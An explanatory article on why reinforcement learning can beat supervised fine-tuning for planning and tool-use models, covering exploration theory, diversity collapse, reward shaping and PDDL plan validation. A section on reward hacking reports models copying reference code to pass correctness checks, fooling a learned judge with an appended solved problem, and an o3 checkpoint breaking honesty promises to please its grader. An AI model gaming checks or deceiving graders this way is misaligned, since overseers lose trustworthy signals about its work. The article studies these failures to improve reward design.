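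None of this can happen until the model writes A-C-D, and at the exact SFT optimum the probability of going from A to C is zero. Exploration therefore depends on SFT stopping short of its optimum. Suppose SFT leaves a 2% probability of going from A to C, and the untrained row at C gives D a probability of 25%. One rollout in 200 is then A-C-D, and 1,000 rollouts almost certainly include it. If longer SFT reduces the 2% to 0.002%, the chance that 1,000 rollouts include A-C-D is about 0.5%. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model gives every permitted output some probability, but many correct outputs are too rare to appear in any practical number of samples.

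Theorem 4.1 does not carry over to GRPO unchanged, because GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts take A-B-D, one takes A-C-D, and all succeed. Simple policy gradient learns from the new path, but GRPO learns nothing from the group because all 16 rewards are equal. If one of the A-B-D rollouts had failed, each success would have had an advantage of 0.26. GRPO therefore learns little about alternative plans on tasks that the model already solves reliably.

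If RL's benefit lies in the data it generates, SFT on the model's own successes should recover much of it. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, tested this by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 73 counting problems that it sometimes solved, each with one integer answer. Before training, the model solved 67.3% of the test problems. SFT on correct solutions sampled once from the original model left that almost unchanged, at 66.9%, while GRPO reached 77.8%. Three rounds of SFT, with the second and third using new samples from the latest model, reached 70.1%, closing about 30% of the gap between one round of SFT and GRPO. Fresh data therefore explains part of GRPO's advantage. The rest could come from GRPO refreshing its data 300 times or from its use of failures, which Theorem 4.1 leaves out, but the experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

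### Experiments on a graph of 100 nodes

Wang and colleagues tested their account with a one-layer, one-head transformer on a random graph of 100 nodes with an edge probability of 0.15. They put about 20% of the reachable pairs in the training set and sampled ten random-walk paths for each pair. After SFT on these paths, they either continued SFT on the same paths or switched to policy gradient on the same pairs. The test pairs appeared in neither stage.

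Continued SFT steadily lowered test accuracy, while every version of policy gradient raised it. Without a KL penalty, policy gradient reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs. Its test accuracy then began to fall, while the number of different correct paths it produced for each pair shrank to one.

The first result fits the theory, since continued SFT moves the model closer to the recorded counts and reduces the remaining probability on other valid steps. However, the comparison gives RL an advantage besides exploration. The verifier has access to every edge in the graph, so each new path it accepts is additional correct data, whereas continued SFT reuses the same ten paths per pair. A supervised run on new random walks would have shown how much of the gain comes from having new paths, regardless of their source.

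The team also built a Blocksworld graph from the 73 possible arrangements of four blocks and sampled 50,000 paths through it for SFT. Every legal move appeared in the data at least once, yet the SFT model's weights captured some of the rarer moves poorly. Policy gradient training improved the weights. All pairs of arrangements were in the training data, so this experiment measures how well the weights represent the graph and doesn't test new tasks. Each arrangement was also a single token, so the model never had to read a description of the blocks.

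### Why policy gradient loses alternative plans

The loss of alternative correct outputs during RL is called diversity collapse. Theorem 4.3 explains why it can continue after the model has stopped making mistakes. Suppose that at A the model is equally likely to choose B or C, and both always lead to D. In a batch of four rollouts, three happen to go through B. The update raises B's score and lowers C's, and with a step size of 0.1, the probability of B rises to 55%.

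The reward does not push the model back toward an even split. In the next batch, the model is expected to choose B more often, but the update also subtracts the number of times it was expected to choose B. The expected change in both scores is therefore zero, and the actual change is random. Over many updates, random imbalances accumulate. By the theorem, the expected distance from an even split over the valid steps, measured as a KL divergence, never falls from one update to the next. The theorem doesn't give a rate, but in the experiment the model ended up with only one path per pair.

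As long as the model still makes mistakes, the collapse has a stronger cause. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) show in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that under GRPO the expected push on a correct output is proportional to its current probability. If the model writes A-B-D 60% of the time, A-C-D 20% of the time and an invalid plan otherwise, A-B-D gets three times the push, although both plans work. This widens the gap, which makes the next push more unequal. Most groups of sampled outputs don't include a rare plan, and in most of those groups it loses probability as the common plan gains. In a toy experiment with three correct outputs, nearly all the probability ended up on the one that started out ahead, or on an arbitrary one when all outputs started equal.

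The two results apply at different times. Once every rollout in a group succeeds, GRPO makes no update, so the random drift of Theorem 4.3 stops, whereas it continues under simple policy gradient. Under GRPO, the damage happens on tasks the model still sometimes gets wrong.

Collapse also undermines exploration, because a model that always goes from A to B no longer visits C and stops learning about the nodes beyond it. If the model were a table, the row at C would keep its learned values. But a transformer shares weights between rows, so lowering the score of C at A can also lower it for other tasks. This probably explains why test accuracy fell in the experiment.

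A larger model shows a similar split between reaching an alternative and completing it. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an older policy-gradient method, on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression that uses each of three or four given numbers once and equals a target. A program can list every solution, so the researchers could measure what share of them the model found. Between steps 50 and 275 of training, the success rate of a single attempt rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, but the share of all valid solutions found in 320 attempts fell from 34% to 11%. Most of the change was in how solutions began. For openings that the trained model rarely chose, it completed a solution in 1.8% of attempts on its own and in 21.2% when the researchers supplied the first number and operator. With the same help, the step-50 model did so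 in 11.3%. Training had made the model better at finishing these solutions but less likely to start them.

### The double effect of the KL penalty

The KL penalty counteracts the drift towards a single plan, and Theorem 4.4 describes where training then settles. Apart from steps whose probability has already fallen to zero, the probability q of each next step k satisfies

```
q(k) ∝ q_base(k) · exp( p(k) / β )
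```

where q_base is its probability before RL, p is the chance that a path through k turns out valid, and β is the weight of the penalty. (The paper writes β as λ.) Two valid steps with the same p therefore keep the ratio they had before RL.

A good base model might give 90% probability to B, 5% to C and 5% to an invalid step, while a weak one might give 0.1% to the only valid step and the rest to invalid ones. In this example, a valid step always leads to a finished plan and an invalid one never does.

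| β | Good base model: valid steps | Good base model: ratio of B to C | Weak base model: valid steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1% | 18 to 1 | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 99.96% | 18 to 1 | 12.9% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 18 to 1 | 95.7% |

For the good model, the penalty reduces accuracy only slightly and keeps C from disappearing. It preserves the diversity that SFT left but adds none, since it doesn't make C more common. For the weak model, a strong penalty hinders the only step that works.

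On the 100-node graph, a larger penalty kept more distinct paths per pair but limited training accuracy. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues changed the RL training set, adding pairs that SFT had not covered and leaving out some that it had. Without a penalty, the model learned the new pairs well but gradually forgot the old ones. Strong penalties held back learning on the new pairs. The best balance came at β = 0.0001, well below the 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, but the best value for such a small model doesn't indicate the best value for a large one.

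### Learning the value of each step

Q-learning estimates how much reward will follow each possible step, rather than raising the probability of successful paths. After a step from j to k, it moves the estimate for that step towards the reward just received plus the highest estimate for any step from k.

Wang and colleagues first gave a reward of 1 only when the model reached the target by a valid path. Accuracy fell almost to zero on both training and test pairs. To see why, suppose the model jumps from E straight to B, although the graph has no such edge, and then goes on to D. The path gets no reward, but the update for the jump uses only the value estimates at B, which don't depend on how the model got there. The illegal jump from E therefore ends up with the same value as the legal step from A to B. They prove in Theorem 5.1 that at any stable point, all next nodes other than the target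 have equal values, so the estimates no longer contain information about the edges.

They then gave separate rewards for each step, +1 for reaching the target and −1 for following an edge that doesn't exist. With these rewards, Theorem 5.2 shows that the estimates recover the graph. For target D and current node A, they settle as follows:

- B and C, which follow A and lead to D, get 1.
- A node that follows A but cannot reach D gets 0.
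- A node that leads to D but doesn't follow A also gets 0.
- A node with neither property gets −1.

All valid steps tie at 1, so training doesn't push the model towards a single path. The training paths can also come from an older copy of the model, because the update doesn't depend on how likely the current model is to write them. However, the values are so close together that if two valid nodes score 1 and 98 others score 0, ordinary sampling chooses a valid node only 5% of the time. Dividing the scores by 0.1 before sampling raises that to 99.8%.

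In the experiments, Q-learning with step rewards matched policy gradient on the training pairs and clearly beat it on the test pairs. On the Blocksworld graph, Q-learning recovered nearly all the legal moves. But policy gradient received only one score per path, while Q-learning learned which steps were illegal, so the results don't show that Q-learning is the better algorithm. The convergence proof also assumes that training keeps trying every combination of target, current node and next node. There are a million of these in a graph of 100 nodes, and far too many to try in ordinary text. When RL included pairs that SFT had not covered, Q-learning converged more slowly, probably because the initial model often failed on them.

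The failure with a single final reward also depends on the central assumption. The reward depends on whether the path has been valid so far, which an estimate based only on the target and the current node cannot take into account. A language model reads everything it has written, so the theorem doesn't rule out value-based training with only a final reward. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) presents one such method, which checks whether the estimates are consistent over a whole rollout instead of at each step. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) applies it to arithmetic, with one rollout per prompt and no second network.

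### From a small transformer to a language model

The theorems show that exploration can teach a model steps that its demonstrations lack, but not how much of RL's advantage in large models comes from this. A pretrained model begins SFT with broad knowledge, so it may handle the step from C to D sensibly even when no demonstration contains it. A short warm start also stops well short of the optimum that Theorem 3.1 describes. The right tool call often depends on what earlier calls returned, which breaks the assumption that only the target and the current node matter. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes one simplification by training on many different trees, so the model has to learn a search procedure instead of memorising one graph.

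Results from larger models are consistent with the theory but don't isolate exploration as the cause. *CARL* (2026) found that RL beat SFT on planning benchmarks for language models, and it gives two explanations. The first is that a model trained with SFT may memorise the single recorded plan. The second is that the references often contain only the final answer, so SFT cannot teach the reasoning behind it. Demonstrations that include the reasoning could fix this second problem without exploration.

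Some of the weakness may also come from predicting one token at a time. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) trained transformers to predict several future tokens at once. This training is still supervised, but it consistently beat next-token training on star graphs, Countdown and a logic problem. On a star graph, each node after the first branch has only one outgoing edge, so a model that sees the previous node of the reference path can follow that edge without learning to choose the right branch. Predicting several tokens ahead removes this shortcut without exploration.

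### When exploration finds nothing to learn from

The star-graph experiments of Prakash and Buvanesh showed that RL can only reinforce plans that the model samples at least occasionally. Occasional success may still not be enough, because success also has to depend on taking the right steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander et al., 2026) analyses a task with two separate chains of nodes. The model starts somewhere on one chain, moves from node to node, and earns a reward if it stops at the end of the chain it started on. Even moving aimlessly earns the reward about half the time.

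Suppose the model has a 10% chance of hopping to the other chain at each step. If the end is five steps away, it gets there without hopping 59% of the time, so moving forward clearly improves its chance of a reward. If the end is 100 steps away, it almost never arrives without hopping, and after a hop it is equally likely to finish on either chain, so moving forward makes almost no difference to the reward. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer learns to follow the chain in a reasonable time if a fixed share of the training tasks start near the end. If every task starts far from the end, the time needed grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

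They found the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with RL on systems of arithmetic equations. The model solved 52.9% of new problems at difficulty 15 when it trained only on that difficulty, and 96.2% when it trained on a mixture of difficulties from 1 to 15. A mixture from 1 to 10 still gave 91.6%, although none of the training problems were as hard as the test problems. Training on very simple problems alone did not carry over to the hard ones.

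## What does partial credit add to a pass-or-fail reward?

Easier training tasks give a struggling model some successes to learn from. A developer can also keep the hard task and give points for partly correct outputs, which RL researchers call reward shaping. This partial credit lets GRPO learn from groups in which every rollout fails, but it usually changes which behaviour earns the most reward, so training may favour something other than working plans.

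### When every rollout fails

If a model succeeds on 1% of its attempts, a group of eight rollouts has a 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%, chance of containing a success. In the other 92% of groups, every rollout fails and the reward gives GRPO no learning signal. *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, for agents that carry out long computing tasks, 66% of groups still contain no success at a success rate of 5%. *ExTra* (2026) proves that only the KL penalty acts on the model in these groups, so they can only pull it back towards the reference model.

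Developers can discard these groups and sample again. At a 1% success rate, they must sample 13 groups on average, or 104 rollouts, to get one that contains a success. A strong model takes about 12 minutes per rollout on Hu and colleagues' tasks. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews other remedies, including one that bases advantages on how uncertain the model was about each token.

With partial credit, the model can learn from differences between failed plans. Suppose a scorer gives the train plan from earlier 0.2 if it parses, 0.4 if it also follows the schema, and 1 if it works. In a group of four failures, three plans have the date in the wrong format and score 0.2, while one has a valid date but swaps the cities and scores 0.4. GRPO can then make valid dates more likely, even though no plan worked.

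Hu and colleagues describe a group of eight rollouts in which the agent had to rebuild a retail database from damaged files. All eight failed the final check. Two submitted incomplete databases, five reached the limit on text length, and one built a complete database but never submitted it. A pass-or-fail reward gives all eight zero, whereas a progress score separates these outcomes.

### Small differences, large updates

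GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so adding the same amount to every reward or multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change the advantages.

| Group | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| One success, three failures | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Four failures, one slightly better | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
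| The same failures, a tenth of the credit | 0.04, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| One success, with partial credit for failures | 1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.68, −0.15, −0.76, −0.76 |

The update reinforces the plan with the swapped cities as strongly as a plan that works, making both the valid date and the swap more likely. Developers often give partial credit a small weight so that it can't compete with the reward for success, but in a group without a success the weight cancels out. The weight matters only in mixed groups like the one in the last row, where the near miss is penalized much less than the other failures.

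*GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) describes the same loss of information when developers add several rewards. In a group of two rollouts, totals of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2. The obvious remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. The success in the first row would then get an advantage of 0.75, five times the 0.15 for the slightly better failure in the second row.

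They tested this remedy on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using one reward for the output format and another for similarity to reference tool calls. These are averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard:

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| Each reward normalised separately | 32.8% | 80.7% |

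Without division by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format, possibly because the format reward ranged only from 0 to 1 while the similarity reward ranged from −3 to 3, so groups that differed only in format produced weak updates. If so, the division made the format learnable by amplifying small reward differences, the same effect that makes a small hint risky. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) notes that dividing by the standard deviation has repeatedly made training more stable.

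The method in the last row normalises each reward before adding them, so a rollout ahead on both rewards gets twice the reinforcement of one ahead on only one. A rollout ahead only on format still gets full reinforcement for it, however small the format reward was. The gain over GRPO is modest, and Verma describes the method as an idea that failed.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

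In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist with a bonus for riding towards a goal and no penalty for riding away from it. The cyclist rode in circles near the starting point. Klassen (2016) illustrates the problem with a numerical example in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, reaching the goal adds 100, and each step towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. The cyclist therefore gains 2 for a step forward and loses 1 for a step back, so it can go back and forth forever and gain 1 on each round trip.

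Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of bonus that avoids this:

```
F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)
```

Here s is the state before a step and s′ is the state after it. The potential, Φ, is any function that assigns a number to each state, such as an estimate of progress. The discount factor, γ, is a number up to 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. By the theorem, a policy is optimal with this bonus exactly when it is optimal without it. In the cycling example, if γ = 1 and the potential rises by 3 with each step forward, the reward for a step back is −4. The total reward for going back and forth is then −2, the same as without the bonus. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of added bonus can make a worse policy optimal in some task.

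The reason is that the potentials in the middle of a rollout cancel when the bonuses are added up:

```
Σ_t γ^t · F(s_t, s_t+1)  =  γ^T · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)
```

For tasks that end after a finite number of steps, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) also requires every end state to have a potential of zero. The total bonus is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the rollout started.

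All rollouts in a GRPO group start from the same prompt, so they all receive the same total bonus, and GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group's mean. Suppose one rollout makes the correct train search and then fails, while another fails immediately. The first gains 0.5 after the search but loses it at the end, so both finish with the same total. An algorithm that credits individual steps could learn from the 0.5 when it arrives, but GRPO with one score per rollout can't. So when every rollout in a group fails, partial credit gives ordinary GRPO something to learn from only if the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover it.

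*TACO* (2026) rewards tool use with a difference of potentials. It uses the theorem to argue that its design is sound but does not claim a guarantee, partly because GRPO applies the reward to whole groups and rollouts.

### What partial credit makes optimal

Hu and colleagues give up the guarantee deliberately. They keep the potential of the final state in the reward:

```
R = (1 if the rollout passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 · Φ(final state)
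```

Φ runs from 0 to 1, so a rollout that passes earns 1.25 and one that fails earns at most 0.25. Passing every time therefore earns the most. But if a model often fails, the shaped reward can favour an approach that never passes over one that sometimes does, which a pass-or-fail reward would not do. For example, an approach that passes 10% of the time and otherwise makes no progress earns 0.125 on average, while one that never passes but always completes 80% of the work earns 0.20.

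The usual rewards for structured outputs carry the same risk, because points for correct fields, a bonus for valid JSON and a score for similarity to a reference all remain in the final total. Bonuses for particular actions are riskier, since a model can collect them without getting closer to a solution. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus given at every step can favour rollouts that delay finishing, and that even a one-time bonus for a milestone can change which rollouts score higher. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), an extra 0.1 for correct answers that used an image tool made a model call the tool much more often, including on questions it could already answer without the tool.

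Partial credit can still be worth the risk. In *MATCH*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 4,000 tool-use examples with three rewards. The first was all or nothing. The second added up points for the tool's name, the argument names and the argument values. This gives credit for arguments that happen to match even when the tool is wrong, so their own reward, the third, gives credit for arguments only if the tool is right.

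| Reward | Accuracy on API-Bank | Accuracy on the Berkeley leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| No RL | 62.5% | 42.0% |
| All or nothing | 60.5% | 53.9% |
| Points added up | 64.3% | 57.7% |
| Points for arguments only with the right tool | 66.7% | 59.6% |

On API-Bank, a benchmark of tool-use dialogues, training with the all-or-nothing reward made the model slightly worse. Compared with that reward, summing partial credit raised scores by about four points on both benchmarks, and adding the condition on the tool raised them by another two.

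The evidence from longer tasks is weaker. When Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with the pass-or-fail reward alone, its average score stayed at 0.25. With progress credit, it rose to 0.29. The share of tasks the model solved at least once in five attempts rose from 6% to 11%, but this is only one more task in a test set of about 18. Progress credit more clearly reduced computation, from 16.7 GPU-hours per training step to 9.0.

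### Four kinds of reward

How far RL can take a model depends on which outputs the scorer can recognise as good.

| Reward | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Format gate | Whether the output parses and follows the schema | Wrong content in a valid form |
| Reference-matching reward | Similarity to the reference output | Working outputs that nobody recorded |
| Functional reward | What the output achieves | Faults outside the checks |
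| Learned judge | Another model's assessment | Faults that the judge overlooks |

Format rewards help most early in training. *Tool-R0* (2026) gives 0.3 for the required tags, 0.3 for content that parses and 0.4 for a recognisable tool call, so the model can learn from partial successes before correct calls become common. Once every rollout in a group earns the full format reward, it adds the same amount to each and cancels out of the advantages, so it can't improve the model beyond well-formed output.

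Reference-matching rewards go further, because they check content, and they need only the dataset that SFT already uses. Their weakness is that they treat unrecorded valid outputs as wrong. Suppose the assistant has another search tool that would return the same train. The reward in *MATCH* gives each reference call 0.4 for the right tool, 0.3 for the right argument names and 0.3 for the right values, and then averages over the calls. It scores two plans as follows:

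- The plan with the swapped cities gets 0.7 for the search and 1 for the message, an average of 0.85.
- The plan with the other search tool gets 0 for the search and 1 for the message, an average of 0.5, although it works.

In a group that contains both plans, GRPO gives the broken one the larger advantage. SFT also makes the working alternative less likely, but only as a side effect of making the reference more likely. GRPO can lower the alternative's probability directly when the model generates it. The model also loses the benefit of exploration. In the earlier graph example, a scorer that compares paths with the recorded A-B-D would reject A-C-D, so the model would not learn the new route.

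Careful comparison removes some of these errors. Liu, Yin and colleagues parse the JSON first and match calls by tool name, so sending Ana a message before adding the trip to the calendar would not lower the reward. RL with a reference-matching reward can also improve a model by training it on its own prefixes, and if the comparison covers only the tool calls, the model can find its own reasoning before it writes them. But it can't discover from this reward that a different set of calls would also work.

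A functional reward can credit such an alternative. In *TEV*, the reward depends only on the files that the agent leaves behind, so different routes to the same result score the same. Hu and colleagues generate a complete, correct dataset and then damage it in known ways, which gives them the right answer for each stage of the repair. The reward still matches the outcome against a single correct result, so it is functional only with respect to the method. A plan validator is more permissive because it accepts any valid plan that reaches the goal. Functional rewards take more work to build because someone has to supply the environment. A plan can also still pass by coincidence, as with the earlier search for the cheapest train.

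Learned judges can assess qualities that no program can check, such as whether the message to Ana is clear. They need neither a reference nor an environment, but they are easy to fool. In *ScalePRM* (2025), models learned to append an unrelated problem that they had already solved. The judge graded the appended problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero. *RLAR* (2026) found a milder effect, where models trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote outputs about 30% longer than those trained partly on rules.

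### Reward hacking in generated code

Functional rewards can be hacked too. *Kevin* (2025) trained models to rewrite programs from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, as faster code for graphics processors. The reward required the new code to give the right results. Smaller models often copied the original program or wrote code that fell back on it, which gave the right results without any rewriting.

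GRPO's advantage calculation makes this worse. If one rollout in eight copies the original and the other seven fail, the copy gets an advantage of 2.65. The researchers think that copies were often the only rollouts with any reward, so training reinforced them disproportionately. They switched to a stronger model, which could solve more of the tasks without copying. It still sometimes rewrote only the simple operations and left the computationally intensive ones in PyTorch. They fixed the functional reward by adding a format gate that gave zero to any output that used PyTorch's functional operators.

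Hacks of this kind exploit a particular gap in the scorer, but *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that models can also learn to follow whatever they believe their grader rewards. This tendency grew during an RL run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. After fine-tuning on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task, a late checkpoint broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier checkpoint. When the documents had the grader rewarding honesty instead, the late checkpoint broke the promise 9% of the time, compared with 24% for the earlier one.

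Developers can look for gaps before training. Hu and colleagues accept a task only if 14 known tricks all earn zero progress. They also keep the progress scorer's code separate from the final check's, so that a bug in one does not affect the other.

When a model improves on an easy reward at the expense of a hard one, lowering the easy reward's weight may not help. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained models on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first. With a 7-billion-parameter model, halving the weight of the length reward barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit.

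Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. Under GRPO, the larger model's accuracy on the AIME competition rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 2.1% to 29.2%. Verma describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and likewise recommends making the other rewards depend on correctness.

### Adding reward terms in stages

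Some developers change the reward as the model improves. *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains small language models to call tools, began by rewarding valid JSON. Once the model wrote valid JSON reliably, the researchers cut that reward to 0.125 and gave most of the credit to the right tools and arguments. The arguments earned 0.5 because they were harder for the model. The researchers also added a penalty for extra calls. Without one, a model could collect points by making many guesses if the reward only counted matches with the reference.

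GRPO does part of this staging by itself, since a reward that every rollout in a group earns no longer affects the advantages. A schedule can change the balance between reward terms while the rollouts still differ on several of them. *ToolRL* (2025) found that switching abruptly between two stages lowered benchmark performance, while shifting the balance gradually improved it. It also found that scoring tool names, argument names and values separately generally trained better models than using coarser rewards.

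## How much does reinforcement learning add when the output is a plan?

A good reward is worth the effort only if RL produces better plans than SFT would. Three studies compare the two on planning tasks, and the gain from RL ranges from less than one percentage point to almost sixty. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained a small model on classical planning problems. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond ReAct*, trained models to arrange tool calls into a graph. *CARL* covers block stacking, travel itineraries and tool use. Much of the spread comes from differences in the quality of the SFT models, as some were well trained and one did worse than the model it started from.

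### Checking a plan by simulation

Planning researchers usually state their problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file defines the actions, including what each one requires (its preconditions) and what it changes (its effects). A problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. In Blocksworld, where an arm moves blocks one at a time, the action of picking up a block from the table looks like this:

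```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (on-table ?x) (arm-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (not (clear ?x))
               (not (on-table ?x)) (not (arm-empty))))
```

The block must stand on the table with nothing on top of it, and the arm must be empty. Suppose the red block is on the yellow one, and the goal is to have yellow on red. A valid plan takes four steps:

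```
(unstack red yellow)
(put-down red)
(pick-up yellow)
(stack yellow red)
```

VAL, a widely used program for validating PDDL plans, starts from the initial state, checks each step's preconditions and applies its effects, then checks the goal at the end. Without the second line, the arm would still hold the red block at the next step, so VAL would report a failed precondition. One of the RL-trained models in *CARL* made this mistake. VAL accepts any plan that works, so it can supply a functional reward.

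### A six-point gain that depends on one domain

Belcamino and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B using 40,000 examples, 4,000 from each of ten domains in a 2023 planning competition, and set aside a fifth of the examples for validation. Each example contains a domain, a problem, and a reference plan that a classical planner found and VAL confirmed. The test set has 100 new problems from each domain.

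Three epochs of SFT on ordinary PDDL plans produced valid plans for 82.9% of the test problems, the best result in the study. The RL run used a compact format that leaves out time stamps, brackets and the end-of-plan marker. After one epoch of SFT in that format, the model solved 51.9% of problems. One further epoch of GRPO, with rewards from VAL and three rollouts per problem, raised this to 78.1%, compared with 72.2% for three epochs of SFT in the compact format.

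| Valid plans (%) | Ordinary format, 1 SFT epoch | Ordinary format, 3 SFT epochs | Compact format, 3 SFT epochs | Compact format, 1 SFT epoch and 1 RL epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 96 | 90 | 4 | 92 |
| Satellite | 6 | 16 | 16 | 34 |
| Floor-tile | 99 | 100 | 73 | 80 |
| Parking | 10 | 56 | 62 | 14 |
| Average of the other six | 68.2 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 93.5 |
| Average of all ten | 62.0 | 82.9 | 72.2 | 78.1 |

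The last two columns are the fairest comparison because they share a format. RL has the higher average there only because of Blocksworld. Without that domain, SFT averages 79.8% and RL 76.6%.

The 4% in Blocksworld looks more like an unlucky result than a limit of SFT. In the ordinary format, the Blocksworld score went from 96% to 50% and back to 90% over three epochs of SFT, and every figure in the table comes from a single run. Another checkpoint or another run might therefore have removed RL's lead. Still, RL may offer some protection against such drops, because a reward from VAL falls as soon as plans stop working, while the SFT loss can keep improving.

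RL probably failed to improve Parking rather than damaging it, even though the score fell from 62% to 14%. The RL run started after one epoch of SFT, when the model trained on the ordinary format solved only 10% of Parking problems. At that rate, all three rollouts fail 73% of the time. The low starting rate can't be the whole explanation, because Satellite probably started just as low and RL raised it to 34%, the best score of any model.

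The RL epoch took about five times as long as an SFT epoch and used two GPUs instead of one, so the same GPU time would have been enough for about ten epochs of SFT. Validity had already reached 80.1% halfway through the RL epoch, so stopping there would have halved its GPU time.

RL can also save work, because it needs no reference plans after the warm start, and checking a plan takes far less computation than finding one. It saved no work in this experiment, since the planner had already solved every problem.

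### Ranking the failures

Belcamino and colleagues scored each rollout as follows:

- 1 for a valid plan that reaches the goal
- 0.1 for a readable plan that doesn't reach the goal
- 0 for a syntax error or any other failure
- −0.1 for a failed precondition

A plan that VAL cannot read therefore scores higher than a plan with one illegal step. In a group with one unreadable plan and two plans with failed preconditions, the unreadable plan gets an advantage of 1.41, the same as a working plan gets in a group with two unreadable ones. This ranking is hard to justify, though after an epoch of SFT, syntax errors are probably rare enough for it to do little harm.

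*SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also uses VAL but ranks failures more sensibly. Its planning problems include safety rules, such as never placing a block on a fragile one. Plans with format errors get the lowest reward, followed in increasing order by plans that break a safety rule, plans with a failed precondition, plans that run safely but miss the goal, and plans that succeed.

Each of the three middle categories has its own range of rewards, and the ranges don't overlap. In the first two, a plan earns more the later its first violation occurs. The reward divides the position of that violation by the length of the reference plan. Dividing by the length of the model's own plan would let a model raise its score by writing shorter plans. For plans that miss the goal, the reward depends on how many parts of the goal they achieve.

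| Successful plans (%) | Qwen3-14B, SFT | Qwen3-14B, SFT and RL | Llama-8B, SFT | Llama-8B, SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 70 | 88 | 50 | 78 |
| Ferry | 86 | 96 | 80 | 88 |
| Grippers | 92 | 98 | 66 | 82 |
| Spanner | 100 | 100 | 92 | 94 |
| Average | 87.0 | 95.5 | 72.0 | 85.5 |

RL raised success rates most where they were lowest after SFT, and neither model's success rate fell in any domain. Safety violations fell from 4.0% to 0.5% of plans for Qwen3-14B and from 6.5% to 2.0% for Llama-8B. Each domain has only 50 test problems, so the average gains correspond to 17 more successes out of 200 for Qwen3-14B and 27 more for Llama-8B.

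These gains are larger and more consistent than those Belcamino and colleagues found, but the better reward may not explain the difference. Fan and colleagues used 500 problems per domain for SFT and another 500 for RL, so the final models had trained on twice as many problems as the SFT models. SFT alone on all 1,000 would have shown how much the additional problems contributed.

### Tool plans as graphs

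Wei and colleagues represent each plan as a directed acyclic graph. Each node is a tool, and an arrow from one tool to another means the second needs the result of the first. The arrows never form a loop. Two tools can run at the same time if no chain of arrows leads from one to the other.

DeepSeek-V3 generated the training data. It created a workflow from a set of tools, wrote a user request to match, and then generated a new plan from the request alone, which became the reference. Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on 3,000 of these examples with SFT. For RL, they kept only the 787 tasks that the SFT model solved on some attempts and failed on others, and reserved a fifth of them for testing.

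The reward checks the plan in layers and stops at the first failure:

1. A plan that doesn't parse, or that contains a cycle, gets −10.
2. A plan with disconnected parts gets −2.
3. Any other plan gets 5 times its edge F1, plus a bonus of 5 if it matches the reference exactly.

Edge F1 combines precision (the share of the model's arrows that are in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's arrows that the model found). It is twice their product divided by their sum.

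Suppose a user wants to take the first train to Turin, book a hotel for the time of arrival, and send Ana the details of both. The reference plan has three arrows: from the train to the hotel, from the train to the message, and from the hotel to the message. The model's plan leaves out the arrow from the train to the message. The plan's precision is 1 and its recall is 2/3, so its F1 is 0.8 and its reward is 4. A perfect match would get 10. A plan with an extra arrow from the message back to the train would get −10, and one with no arrows to or from the hotel would get −2.

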